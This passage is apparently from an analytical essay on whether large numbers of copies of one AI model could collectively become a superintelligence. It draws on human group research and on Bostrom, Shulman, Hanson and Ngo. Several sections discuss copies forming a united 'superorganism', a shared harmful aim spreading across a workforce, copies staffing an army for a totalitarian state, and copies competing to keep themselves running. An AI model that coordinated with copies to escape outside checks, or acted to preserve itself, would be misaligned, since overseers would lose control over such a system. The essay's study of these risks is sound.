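Bates and Gupta (2016), in *Smart groups of smart people*, ran three studies with 312 people and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that members' intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, whereas a correlation of 0.15 would account for about 2%. They also found no evidence that groups do better when members take more equal turns.

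The choice of tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Blanchard and colleagues point out that typing a text together or planning a shopping trip is not a typical measure of intelligence. They also describe research in which the single group factor appeared only for tasks with a clear strategy and one correct answer. Members' intelligence would probably matter more for a set of logic puzzles than for a set that includes typing.

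In *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), Riedl, Kim and colleagues, including Woolley, provide the largest body of evidence for the group factor, combining 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. How members worked together predicted the group factor most strongly, followed by individual skill and then the group's make-up. In *High-performing teams* (2024), Rowe, Hattie and Munro object that all 22 studies were by Riedl's team and used the same set of online tests, and that the team left out published studies that mostly reached different conclusions. In Rowe and colleagues' own study of 85 students in 29 groups, two factors fitted the results better than one.

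The evidence suggests that group performance depends on more than members' ability, but the 2% and 80% figures are too far apart to show how much more. The finding by Riedl and colleagues carries some weight because of its size, but researchers using other tests need to confirm it.

This dispute affects whether a laboratory using copies should work on a better model or on better organisation. All copies of a model have the same basic ability, so if two equal-sized groups of them perform differently, the cause must be chance or the way the laboratory set them up. If Woolley and colleagues are right, trying out different set-ups could be very worthwhile. The choice of model could still matter a lot, despite the weak correlation they found between group performance and members' intelligence. The average intelligence of randomly formed groups varies less than that of individuals, and the gap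 between an old AI model and a new one may be far larger than the gaps between those groups.

The particular habits of good human groups may not help copies. Software can easily give every copy an equal number of turns, but that would improve results only if equal turns help a group think, rather than merely being a sign that its members already work well together. Copies that exchange text have no faces to read, but a test of reading emotions may measure some broader skill at understanding other people. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* found that the test also predicted how well online groups did when they communicated only by text. It found the group factor in those groups too, where it accounted for 41% of the variation, compared with 49% in groups that met in person. According to Blanchard and colleagues, other researchers did not find a dominant factor in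 text-based groups, so it is uncertain whether even human groups have a general ability when their members only exchange text.

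## Human evidence on crowds, research teams and whole populations

Groups much larger than three might have an advantage on tasks bigger than cracking a ten-letter code. Nobody can run a laboratory experiment with a million people, so the evidence comes from online chess games, records of scientific papers, the tools of whole societies, and a few small experiments that imitate a society.

### Kasparov against the World

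In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's highest-rated chess player, played one game against "the World", a team open to anyone who wanted to vote online. Microsoft appointed four teenage players as coaches. Each recommended a reply to Kasparov's latest move, and the reply with the most votes became the World's move. According to Michael Nielsen's essay *Kasparov versus the World*, about 50,000 people took part, with more than 5,000 voting on a typical move. The World resigned after 62 moves and four months, but Kasparov said he often couldn't tell who was winning.

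Most voters contributed very little. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) estimates that 90–95% of them saw only the coaches' recommendations. The rest met on a bulletin board, where 10 to 20 people became regular analysts. One of the coaches, the fifteen-year-old Irina Krush, collected the best ideas in a public analysis tree, which recorded possible moves, the replies to them and the reasons for rejecting them. People could see which lines others had already ruled out and work on different ones. The World played Krush's recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th.

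Her recommendations drew on many people's work. *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999) describes how she found the World's surprising tenth move herself. But the 15th move was the English grandmaster Jonathan Speelman's idea. On the 16th move, the Russian grandmaster Alexander Khalifman e-mailed her to point out a mistake in her analysis, and she looked more seriously at the move that the World then played.

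The weak voters did little harm because their votes were spread over many different moves. On one turn, 2.4% of the votes were for illegal moves, and obviously bad moves sometimes got up to 10%. Organisation seems to have mattered more than numbers. In an earlier game, the former world champion Anatoly Karpov easily beat a crowd that had much less help in coordinating its votes.

Complete computer analysis of the endgame has since shown that the World team's fatal mistake was its 54th move, which Krush and others on the bulletin board had recommended. The other three coaches had proposed two different moves, both of which would have drawn, but by then voters were so used to following one line of analysis that seeing better alternatives didn't help. Many members of the team blamed the defeat on technical failures in two other votes. On move 51, an inferior move narrowly beat the one Krush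 and the bulletin board wanted, and some people claimed to have rigged the vote. On move 58, her recommendation reached Microsoft late, and voters chose a move that lost quickly. Neither vote was decisive, because the World could still have drawn at move 54 and by move 58 was lost whatever it played.

Nielsen concludes from the game that large groups can solve creative problems far beyond any member's ability. A chess player who commented on his essay disagreed, arguing that a few strong players had found the moves while thousands followed. He put Kasparov about 300–400 rating points above Krush, a gap at which the stronger player normally scores 85–91% of the points. But he thought three grandmasters analysing together, at one move a day, would be favourites against Kasparov. Slow play also let everyone consult books and try out moves on a board, which reduced Kasparov's advantage in calculating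 in his head.

I think the commenter is mostly right. The game is good evidence that a few dozen organised people can come close to someone much better than any of them, but weak evidence that thousands can do more. It was only one game, and Kasparov had help from advisers and computers and read the World's bulletin board.

Later games don't settle the matter. Paul's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player* reports that Magnus Carlsen drew with the crowd in 2025, a year after Viswanathan Anand beat one of about 70,000 people. The larger crowd did better, but against a different opponent, and it too had advisers, according to The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* (2025).

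The core of analysts is the closest comparison for copies, since a laboratory's copies would all be about equally strong. Dozens of copies might similarly make up for a gap in ability if they divided up the possible lines and could show each other why a move fails. But the human analysts had different knowledge and styles, while copies might all overlook the same moves.

### Large and small research teams

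Science offers far more cases than chess. Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They wanted to know whether a piece of work replaced earlier ideas or built on them, which they measured with the disruption index:

$$D = \frac{n_F - n_B}{n_F + n_B + n_R}$$

For a scientific paper, n_F is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, n_B is the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and n_R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself. D is 1 if all of these later papers cite the paper but none of its references, and −1 if they all cite both.

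In a 2017 preprint of the study, based on somewhat less data, as teams grew from one member to fifty, the disruptiveness of their papers fell by 70%, that of their patents by 30% and that of their software by 50%. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a highly cited paper, but 72% more likely to write a highly disruptive one. Larger teams built more on recent, popular work. They also combined ideas from distant fields more often, but this trend reversed beyond about eight to ten members.

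Some of the effect of team size might arise because different people work in small and large teams, but nearly two-thirds of it remained when Wu and colleagues compared the same scientists across teams of different sizes and took the topic into account. That comparison is relevant to copies because they would also be the same "person" in every team. If the effect is real, a laboratory might get different kinds of ideas from the same 10,000 copies by organising them as a thousand teams of ten instead of one large team.

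Researchers now dispute whether larger teams are less disruptive. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) cites two earlier regression studies, one of which found that larger teams were more disruptive, while the other found no relationship. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that the original result comes mostly from the length of reference lists. Larger teams cite more sources, and each extra source tends to lower the disruption index (D).

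Suppose 30 later papers cite a paper but none of its references, 10 cite both, and 60 cite only the references. Then D is 0.2. Now suppose the paper had one more reference, a popular one that 15 of the first 30 papers and 100 papers not yet counted also cite. D drops to −0.05, although the paper's contribution is the same.

When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references so that papers by teams of all sizes had similar numbers of them, D rose with team size instead of falling. They also proposed a new index, which calculates D for one reference at a time and averages the results. On this index, average disruption rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new index also separates Nobel Prize-winning papers and other recognised breakthroughs from ordinary papers much better than D.

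In their reply, *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) show that the new index can hardly give a famous paper a low score. If a famous paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references has 100, the score for that reference is at least 0.8, even if every paper that cites the reference also cites the famous paper. Most reference lists contain many little-cited works, which pull the average up. One Nobel-winning paper extended another group's months-old discovery of an unusual state of matter. It scores −0.55 on the old index and +0.61 on the new one. Of 107 Nobel papers with negative scores on the old index, 106 have positive scores on the new one.

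This criticism seems strong. It also suggests that the new index may pick out Nobel papers partly because they have so many citations. Larger teams' papers also tend to get more citations, which could explain some of the rise with team size. But the reply only partly supports the original claim. Lin and colleagues found that, among papers with equally long reference lists, those by several authors were more likely than solo papers to be in the lowest 5% on the old index. This shows that teams more often produce work that builds strongly on earlier ideas, but they could also more often produce work that replaces those ideas. The two sides also disagree about whether the old index falls as reference lists get longer.

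Neither result is much evidence about the effect of the total number of researchers. In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, James Evans, who co-wrote the original study, recommends funding many small and largely disconnected efforts. This is advice about how to divide a research community, and a large community can support more such efforts than a small one.

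### Population size and complex skills

No one person could invent a kayak from scratch. People inherit designs, sometimes improve them and pass them on, a process anthropologists call cumulative culture. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) that this process works better in larger populations.

Henrich's main example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the island had perhaps 4,000 inhabitants, whose tools were much simpler than those used on the mainland. They didn't make bone tools or eat fish, although archaeologists have found evidence of both at older Tasmanian sites. Henrich suggested that the population had been too small to keep its more difficult skills.

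In his model, everyone in each new generation tries to imitate the most skilled member of the previous one. Most do worse than their teacher, but a few do better by luck or insight. The best new learner then becomes the next teacher. The expected change in the best level of skill is

$$\Delta z = -\alpha + \beta\,(\ln N + 0.577)$$

where N is the number of learners, α measures how far a typical learner falls short of the teacher, and β measures how widely learners vary. (The 0.577 comes from the bell-like but lopsided distribution that Henrich chose.) A larger N means more chances for someone to surpass the teacher. Skill improves only if N is above e^(α/β − 0.577). If α/β is 7, the threshold is about 600 people, and if it is 9, about 4,500. A society of 2,000 would therefore keep improving the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one.

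Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested the idea on fishing tools in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010). They compared ten island societies, from Malekula, with 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tools, to Hawaii, with 275,000 people and 71 kinds. Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula but only about five and a half times as many kinds of tools. Larger societies tended to have more kinds, but the relationship was loose. Yap had 43 kinds with fewer than 5,000 people, while the Trobriand Islands had 19 with 8,000.

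Islands differ in many ways besides population, so experiments are useful. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013), in *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity*, had groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people play a computer game. Players saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, then made their own versions over many rounds while learning from others in their group. Larger groups lost less of the original knowledge, made more improvements and were more likely to keep both skills. Sixteen people make eight times as many attempts as two, so the experiment can't show that the larger groups used their effort better. But an isolated pair that forgets how to make the net may never recover the skill, however long it plays.

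In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Krist Vaesen and colleagues objected that Henrich's model works only under implausible conditions. It assumes that learners can find and imitate the best practitioner in the whole population, but people in small societies often learn from their parents. If everyone learned only from a parent, adding more families would do little for any of them. They also argued that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence conflicts with the model's predictions.

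Henrich, Boyd, Derex and others replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016) that models with other assumptions about learning also give larger populations an advantage. They added that the relevant number is how many people can learn from each other, which a census may not show. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because archaeologists rarely know who was in contact with whom. The experiments show that the mechanism can work, but it is much less certain that it explains what happened in Tasmania.

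The objection about finding the best teacher may matter less for copies, because a laboratory can send one copy's discovery to all the others at once. The laboratory still has to work out which discovery is best, which is easy if the discovery is a faster program but hard if it is a new theory of history.

### Groups that are only partly connected

Derex and Boyd found in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016) that groups did better when members could see only some of each other's work than when everyone could see everything. Groups of six tried to develop a virtual medicine by combining ingredients. Two lines of development led to better and better medicines, and the best ones required combining the results of both.

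In some groups, each player could learn from all the others. The remaining groups were split into subgroups with limited contact between them. The fully connected groups soon copied whichever line was doing best and neglected the other. The partly connected groups kept a wider range of solutions, and some of them combined the two lines into complex medicines that no fully connected group produced.

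Both kinds of group had the same number of players, so the advantage came from organisation rather than size. It also depends on the task, because Derex and Boyd designed theirs to reward combining two separate lines. In *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had groups of 16 search a virtual landscape for the best place to drill for oil, and groups whose connections let information spread quickly did better. Isolation probably helps most when an early success would lead everyone to abandon a line of work that will be valuable later.

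Partial connection would be easy to arrange for copies. A laboratory could divide 10,000 of them into 500 teams, let each team work alone for a week, and then have the teams exchange a few members or the most promising results. The World's analysis tree instead focused everyone on the same lines, which saved effort but left the team vulnerable when the favoured line was wrong.

But separating copies does not by itself make them different. The players in Derex and Boyd's experiment could end up on different lines because they tried different combinations early on. Copies could do the same if their random draws led to different first steps. Small teams would help, since chance had more influence on small groups in the naming game. But if the model were much more likely to choose one first step than any other, all 500 teams would probably take it, and the laboratory would have to assign them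 different starting points.

### What copies could reproduce

Large human populations gain from independent exploration, from keeping rare successes and from specialisation. Copies of one AI should be much better than people at keeping successes, because a laboratory can store a useful program or trained model and duplicate it exactly. One backup may be enough to preserve a skill that a human society would need thousands of people to preserve. Written notes are less reliable, because a copy can misunderstand them or leave out an important detail.

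In Henrich's formula, perfect copying makes α zero, so a group of any size improves and adding copies only changes how fast. If each generation is a round in which all the copies try to improve on the best result so far, ten copies gain about 2.9β per round and a million gain about 14.4β. A hundred thousand times as many copies would therefore make progress about five times as fast. Henrich did not design the formula for AI, and it assumes that improvements never get harder to find and that learners vary independently. Copies that make similar attempts would have a smaller β and gain less at every group size, but the human evidence cannot show how much smaller β would be.

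Specialisation is harder to judge. Nobody has time to master every craft, and a society of 200 people can't easily spare one for a lifetime of boatbuilding. A larger society can support more specialists, who trade what they make. But one AI model may already know a good deal about boatbuilding, medicine and law, so a few copies might cover a range of knowledge that humans need a large population to cover.

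Large numbers of copies would matter more if the work required knowledge that was not in the original training. If thousands of copies each spent months studying a different enzyme, together they would learn far more than one copy could in the same time, much as the scientists in a field together know more than any one of them. Human history suggests that pooling knowledge in this way can be very powerful, but the people who built scientific fields also had different educations, interests and ways of thinking. Neither the chess games nor the experiments show how much large groups gained from accumulated knowledge and how much they gained because their members were different to begin with.

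## The argument that connected copies could become a superintelligence

Human organisations take decades to train their members, lose much of what the members know when they leave, and put great effort into getting people to work towards the same goal. Copies of an AI might avoid most of these costs. The argument that enough of them could therefore become a superintelligence has four premises:

1. A laboratory has to train an expert only once. It can then copy the expert, memories included, for the price of the computing.
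2. Copies can share what they learn much faster than people can, even by passing on changes to their weights.
3. Copies have the same aims, which removes much of the bargaining and distrust that slow human organisations down.
4. Human organisations can already do things that no individual can.

If all four premises hold, an organisation of human-level copies should outperform a human organisation of the same size, and it could grow far larger. Whether it would reach Bostrom's threshold of vastly outperforming every existing company and scientific field depends on how much each premise adds.

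The first three premises appear briefly in Bostrom's book. According to *Superintelligence 5*, he lists advantages of digital minds, including that people can copy them at will, that the copies could have well-aligned goals, and that some kinds of digital minds could share memories.

Two longer works discuss whole brain emulations, hypothetical programs that imitate a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's job. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that copies of one emulation would form groups so united that members would sacrifice themselves for the group. He applied the idea to intelligent software in general in a talk that year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. The economist Robin Hanson also expects enormous numbers of copied emulations in *The Age of Em* (2016),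 but he pictures them in a recognisable economy with firms, wages and contracts. Some of what these works say doesn't carry over to AI models, because an emulation would start with a person's memories, tiredness and perhaps fear of death.

### Training one expert and copying it

A hospital chain that wants a thousand surgeons needs a thousand people to go through medical school. A laboratory that wants a thousand copies of an AI surgeon trains one. Each copy then costs

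$$\frac{F}{N} + c$$

where F is the cost of training the first expert, N is the number of copies and c is the cost of the computing that one copy uses. If the training costs $1 billion, it adds $1 million to the cost of each of a thousand copies, but only $1,000 to the cost of each of a million.

Large numbers also make deeper training worthwhile. Suppose an extra $100 million of training makes each copy 1% more productive, and each copy does $100,000 worth of work a year. With 100 copies, the extra training brings in $100,000 a year. With a million copies, it brings in $1 billion. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel therefore expects companies to give AI workers far more expertise than any employee has, such as a doctorate in every relevant field and close knowledge of all the company's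 software. (He is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.)

A laboratory can also use copies to find out which training works best. Shulman imagines giving thousands or millions of copies different educations, testing them all, and using the best performers as templates for the next generation. Hanson similarly expects employers to want a lot of variation among trainees but very little among finished workers. A million copies have an advantage over ten here because the laboratory keeps only the best result, but it needs reliable tests.

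Copying memories saves time too. Shulman suggests saving an emulation's state when it is at its most productive. The operator would then run a fresh copy of that state for each short task and delete the copy afterward. He thinks this could increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour or so, because people spend much of their time tired, distracted or asleep. Hanson puts the saving at a factor of two or three, and adds that these short-lived copies give up the chance to learn from their work.

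AI models don't sleep, so they would gain less from being copied at the right moment. But suppose a model needs ten hours to read and understand a company's software, and then has 200 separate one-hour jobs to do on it. Two hundred copies that all start from scratch would use 2,200 hours of computing, 2,000 of them for reading. If the laboratory saves the state of one copy after the reading and starts the others from there, the total is 210 hours. One copy working alone would also need 210 hours, so copying cuts the finishing time to 11 hours without using more computing.

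In a company made up of a million copies of one brilliant software engineer, everyone would be good at the same things, and nobody would know how to run a factory or calm an angry customer. Human organisations draw on people with very different skills, and copying one person does not reproduce that range.

Missing facts are probably the smaller part of the problem. Patel points out that even a small language model stores more facts about particle physics and leaky drains than any non-expert knows, because facts take up so little space. He expects AI workers to share most factual knowledge and to specialise in complex skills and tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and find hard to write down. A company could train one version of its model as a data-centre operator and another as a negotiator, then make thousands of each. It could also copy a team that had worked well together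 and assign the copies to a thousand projects.

This seems a good answer, but it makes the copies less uniform, and the next two premises depend on that uniformity. It is also unclear how much two specialists would differ if both started from the same model. They might both keep any blind spot that their separate training never corrected, and in the experiments with mixed groups, using different models helped more than using different personas.

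In Hanson's scenario, most wages go to about 1,000 "clans", each consisting of all the copies of one person, and good teams combine different sources of information and styles of thinking. Teams may draw their members from several clans, according to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book. But Hanson assumes that people understand emulated brains too poorly to change them much. A laboratory can retrain an AI model more freely, so it might need far fewer than a thousand originals.

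### Sharing what the copies learn

When an experienced engineer retires, a successor may need years to learn what the engineer knew. Copies of an AI can pass on what they know in at least three ways.

| What one copy passes on | Who can use it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Text, such as reports and notes | Any model, and people too | Leaves out whatever the writer didn't think to mention |
| A saved state, including everything in the context | Copies with the same weights | Takes up memory, and two saved states do not simply add up to one |
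| Changes to the weights | Copies with the same, or nearly the same, weights | May make the model worse at other tasks |

People can't copy a saved state or a change to the weights from one brain to another. When a model learns from an example, the training program calculates a gradient, a long list of numbers that shows how a small change to each weight would affect the error. If N copies have the same weights θ, and copy i gets the gradient g_i from its own experience, the laboratory can update all of them at once:

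$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i$$

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Every copy ends up with the weights that a single learner would have if it had gone through all N experiences in one batch. Laboratories already train large models on thousands of chips in much this way. As Genewein and colleagues note, copies can share learning at this level only if they are alike, since a gradient calculated for one set of weights means little for a very different set.

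If 10,000 copies each spend eight hours answering customers' questions, they collect 80,000 hours of experience in a day, which would take one copy about nine years without a break. Patel imagines a central model that absorbs all this experience and continually sends out updated copies. He calls it "mega-Sundar", after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and compares it to Tesla's self-driving software, which learns from millions of drivers.

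How much the copies learn from each other depends on how much their experiences differ. In *Help Me Imagine*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson considers people whose copies live similar lives elsewhere. They might try to keep their lives similar so that their copies' experiences stay relevant to them, but a copy that does exactly the same things may have nothing new to teach. Similarly, the copies may spend much of those 80,000 hours of customer service answering the same forty questions, which would give them little to learn from each other.

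Copies that have done different things, perhaps for a long time, have the most to teach each other, but their lessons may be the hardest to combine. Hanson raised this problem in the blog post *Shulman On Superorgs*. Once copies have adapted to different tasks, it may be hard to merge them into one mind with all their skills. The version that does best on average may be much worse at each task than the specialist for that task.

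A model with two weights, a and b, shows how merging can fail. It multiplies its input by a and then by b. Two copies train separately, and both learn to multiply by 4.

| | a | b | Multiplies its input by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Second copy | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Average of their weights | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |

Each copy gives the right answer, but the average of their weights gives a wrong one because the copies reached the answer in different ways. The average would have worked if their weights had stayed close, say at 2.1 and 1.9 for one copy and 1.9 and 2.1 for the other. Frequent updates would keep them close, but then they would learn to be one generalist rather than two specialists. Real models have billions of weights and sometimes merge better than this, particularly if they separated recently. Forgetting is another problem, because training a model on one task often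 makes it worse at another.

A laboratory can avoid averaging by training the central model on records of the specialists' work. The model then learns the skills without combining the specialists' weights, so it doesn't matter how far those weights have drifted apart. But this takes more computing, and Genewein and colleagues warn that records of what another agent saw and did may not be enough to learn how to make decisions. Suppose a copy that works as a doctor gives a drug only to patients who look strong, but doesn't write down how they look. The records will show that patients who took the drug did well, and a model trained on them may wrongly learn that the drug helped.

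Today's AI agents communicate mainly in text. Patel expects future copies to exchange their internal representations directly, with almost no misunderstandings, but he also mentions that it may be worth keeping something like words, because a narrow channel forces the sender to work out what matters. Genewein and colleagues report a related argument from N. Lawrence, that people form deep, abstract models of the world partly because they can take in and pass on so little information. If this is right, copies that could send each other everything might understand less of what they receive.

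The second premise is therefore strongest when many copies do similar work and learn lessons that all of them can use, as a fleet of customer-service copies would. Two copies that started from the same model a year ago and now work as a chemist and a lawyer would probably still have to communicate in writing.

### Wanting the same things

Managers sometimes care more about expanding their department than about the company doing well, and employees hide mistakes. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, which arises when the person doing the work has different aims, and usually different information, from the person they work for. Patel thinks a fully automated firm wouldn't have this problem. Copies of one AI executive could replace all of Google's 30,000 middle managers, review every software change and conduct every negotiation, all following one plan.

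Shulman explains how an organisation might get workers whose aims it can rely on. It would exhaustively test one saved emulation, using psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of its software. Every copy would start with the aims that passed, but experience might change them, so each copy would work only briefly before a fresh copy of the saved state replaced it. To show how far such loyalty could go, he imagines a war in which whoever strikes first wins but loses 90% of its own population to retaliation. Ordinary individuals would each face a 90% chance of death, but for members of a superorganism, his term for such a united group, the loss would differ little from the deletion and replacement they go through every day.

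Copying can also create trust between minds with different aims. Hanson describes a "safe", a sealed computer that returns a single yes or no. Suppose Ann wants Bob to approve a deal for reasons she must keep secret. A copy of Ann and a copy of Bob go into the safe, Ann's copy explains everything, and Bob's copy answers whether Bob would agree if he knew. The operator then deletes both copies. Bob gets an answer from a copy whose judgment he trusts, and Ann's reasons stay secret.

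Copies with identical values can still want incompatible things, as when each wants to keep itself running but there is only enough computing for one. Shulman proposes a solution for emulations that care only about their own future selves. If A is about to split into B and C, and cares equally about both, it has a reason to make them care about each other, which works if A can change what its successors want. A laboratory would have the same motive, but it would also need a reliable way to give a model aims that don't depend on which copy it is.

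Hanson doubts that aims are easy to keep separate from the rest of a mind. He reads Shulman as treating values as a small file that every part of the organisation can use unchanged. But when parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change along with their skills, and finding and correcting every difference could take a lot of work. He points out that evolution and human institutions tend to produce shared values within a brain or a team, but much less within a nation. Shulman could reply that none of those systems could restore its members from a saved state.

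A copy that is restored to its saved version every hour forgets what it learned in that hour. Hanson thinks that relying on brief copies of one central version could greatly reduce innovation. A laboratory might preserve some of the learning by letting each copy leave notes, which people or other copies could check before adding the lessons to the saved version. But the copies' aims can drift further if they have more freedom to learn between checks.

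Copies that share exactly the same aims still have to coordinate. Two drivers who both want to avoid a crash still have to pass on opposite sides, and the copies in the naming game needed many rounds to settle on one word, although none gained from disagreement. Richard Ngo discusses a subtler difficulty in *AGIs as collectives* (2020). When a group of AIs trains on a shared task, it is hard to tell which members deserve credit for the result. An agent that starts to learn a new skill may get in the others' way at first, which lowers the group's reward and teaches the agent to stop trying. Copies of a model that trained alone may be especially unprepared for teamwork.

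Hanson also argues that people can already get most of the benefits easily through property rights, contracts and trade. An emulation could even agree to the terms of its working life before anyone created it. In a separate Overcoming Bias post on cooperation and specialisation, he compares copy clans to the extended families of farming societies. These families cooperated well, but industrial societies weakened them because the families favoured relatives over better-qualified strangers and discouraged people from moving to new jobs. He expects firms to be equally wary of clans of copies. This is a reasonable warning against giving every job to one model out of loyalty, but it applies less to a single laboratory that owns all the copies and can retrain or reassign them at will.

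Every copy also shares any fault in the original. An auditor who is a copy of the accountant may overlook the accountant's mistake, and if testing misses a harmful aim in the original, the whole workforce has it. Shulman writes that a government could staff its army, police and bureaucracy with copies of a few saved minds, and use them to protect a liberal constitution or to create a permanent totalitarian state.

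Patel also sees a need for outside checks. The principal-agent problem would return in a worse form between the AI workers, who know everything about the company, and the shareholders, who know roughly nothing. Drawing on the writer Gwern Branwen, he argues that a firm's internal planning has to be checked against some outside measure of success, which in a market economy means profits and losses. He expects firms to grow much larger as coordinating work internally becomes cheaper, but a firm that took over the whole economy would lose that measure. A very large group of copies would face a similar problem with any project whose success takes years to judge.

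### What large organisations prove

Ngo writes that humans became a threat to chimpanzees because millions of humans built up knowledge over generations and became far more capable as a group. A single unarmed human poses little threat to a chimpanzee. He thinks the same could happen with AI even if a laboratory trains only one AGI, because there will be strong incentives to copy it and to let the copies share what they find. Each copy could take on any role, so the group could reorganise itself freely.

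The example combines two advantages, because a human is also cleverer than a chimpanzee, and in particular much better at learning from others. A million chimpanzees would not have invented the rifle. A comparison among humans is more convincing. People 20,000 years ago had brains much like ours, and what we can do that they couldn't is mostly due to accumulated knowledge and better organisation. So organisation can achieve a great deal if each member can understand and extend what the others have done. A human-level copy can presumably do this for most of the problems that humans have made progress on.

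Human organisations also depend on specialists. Genewein and colleagues argue that groups of people are more capable than individuals mainly because members can work in parallel and because specialisation makes the group diverse, so it can do things a homogeneous group could not. Specialisation also frees up time. They note that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had had to grow or hunt his own food, even with access to every relevant scientific text.

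For AI, the equivalent of free time would be spare computing power. If a specialist model a tenth of the size does a job as well as the general model, the laboratory can run ten times as many copies, and it can use some of the computing power it saves to train more specialists. Genewein and colleagues think this process could reinforce itself. But they also say that today's AI groups often gain more from parallel work than from specialisation, and that it is unclear whether this will change.

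The most promising arrangement probably lies between a million identical copies and a million different minds. A laboratory could train a thousand kinds of specialist and run a thousand copies of each. Copies of the same kind would share weight updates, while different kinds would communicate in text. The range of ideas would depend more on the number of kinds than on the number of copies, which would determine how much work gets done. Hanson expects something similar in the labour market for emulations, where all the workers in a certain range of jobs would be copies of one intensively trained original. He thinks these copies would agree on values more easily, but sees no reason why this should lead to much more coordination on a larger scale.

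None of this helps if a problem needs a better mind than any member has. Ngo himself writes that a human with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary humans working together. The parts of one brain developed to work with each other, while two people can only talk. He gives no evidence for this claim, and nobody can test it directly, but chess engines suggest the same thing, and so does the fact that a hundred six-year-olds cannot do the mathematics that one good mathematician can, even if they cooperate well.

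Copies probably couldn't get around this by connecting so closely that they become one larger mind. A large model works well because its parts trained together, and connecting a thousand copies after their training doesn't do the same. The laboratory might get more from using the computing to train one larger model. A commenter on Ngo's essay doubts that there is a sharp line between one AI and many, and proposes testing whether two sets of computers would each still pursue goals on their own if someone cut all the cables between them. Copies that exchanged their internal states, as Patel imagines, might come close to being one mind by this test.

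Ngo's essay contains a partial reply. The parts of a single mind fit together rigidly, whereas a group can change its own rules, and people find it much easier to improve how they work together than to improve their brains. Copies could redesign their organisation many times in a year. They might also produce a better model, in line with Bostrom's claim that each form of superintelligence could lead to the others. The group could then solve the problem indirectly, but only if it can design a better mind.

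Participants in the reading group on Bostrom's book disagreed about whether more minds lead to more major discoveries. One had counted significant advances in science and technology from four lists, and claimed that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists had grown by about as much, so the total number of advances had hardly changed. He blamed organisation, since researchers can read only a small part of what others write. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One, who had worked on the material graphene, said that the first prize-winning experiments were fairly simple but later ones became extraordinarily difficult.

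The counts come from one commenter, and lists of great discoveries tend to include only a limited number from each generation, so they are weak evidence that extra scientists achieve nothing. Which of the two explanations is right still matters for copies. If the main obstacle is that nobody can keep up with the literature, copies that read quickly and share updates could do much better than human scientists. If discoveries instead get harder over time, copies would also need to keep growing in number or ability to maintain the pace.

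### Enough copies, or enough difference

Genewein and colleagues say that running more instances of a model would not make the model itself more intelligent, but could be enough to staff large organisations that are collectively much more capable. They find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level instances, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, would be the step from AGI to superintelligence.

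Some arithmetic supports their argument. If their standard for superintelligence refers to 30,000 experts, a system has to do in one year what those experts would do in ten, which is 300,000 expert-years of work. Running at human speed, the 100 million copies in their five-year illustration would do 100 million years of work in one year, more than 300 times as much.

But the two amounts of work differ in kind, because the copies would be about as capable as the median human. A hundred million people of average ability could not replace the world's best 30,000 physicists, so the laboratory would first have to train its copies to expert level, as the first premise says it can. The imagined step also includes a large gain in speed, which makes it weaker support for the view that numbers alone are enough.

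They take no side on the narrower question of how far a homogeneous group of language models can gain from working together, even with different prompts and contexts, calling it "an open research question". They also describe two very different futures without choosing between them. In one, huge numbers of nearly identical AIs constantly share knowledge and cooperate closely, somewhat like the Borg in *Star Trek*. In the other, highly varied specialists compete and trade in something like a market.

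The two halves of their view are compatible, because a group can do an enormous amount of work without being more than the sum of its members. A hundred million uniform copies that only divided up the work could still search every page of the medical literature for side effects, or check a whole country's software for security holes, far faster than any human organisation. But they would all fail on a problem that needed an idea none of them could have. Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence requires superhuman performance on virtually all tasks, so such a group would not meet it unless its members became different enough to help each other or built a better model.

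## How output grows when copies search or divide the work

A majority vote discards any answer that only a few copies reach, even when that answer is right. A laboratory that can't check answers has to accept this, but on many tasks it can do better. To get a faster program, it can run everything its copies write and keep the fastest version. To find the bugs in a huge program, it can give each copy different files. The limits on voting don't directly apply to either task.

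### Many attempts at one problem

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one succeeds, called coverage, is

$$\text{coverage} = 1-(1-p)^N$$

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, which is reasonable when copies with the same prompt work on one particular problem. If the copies share a blind spot on that problem, p is low.

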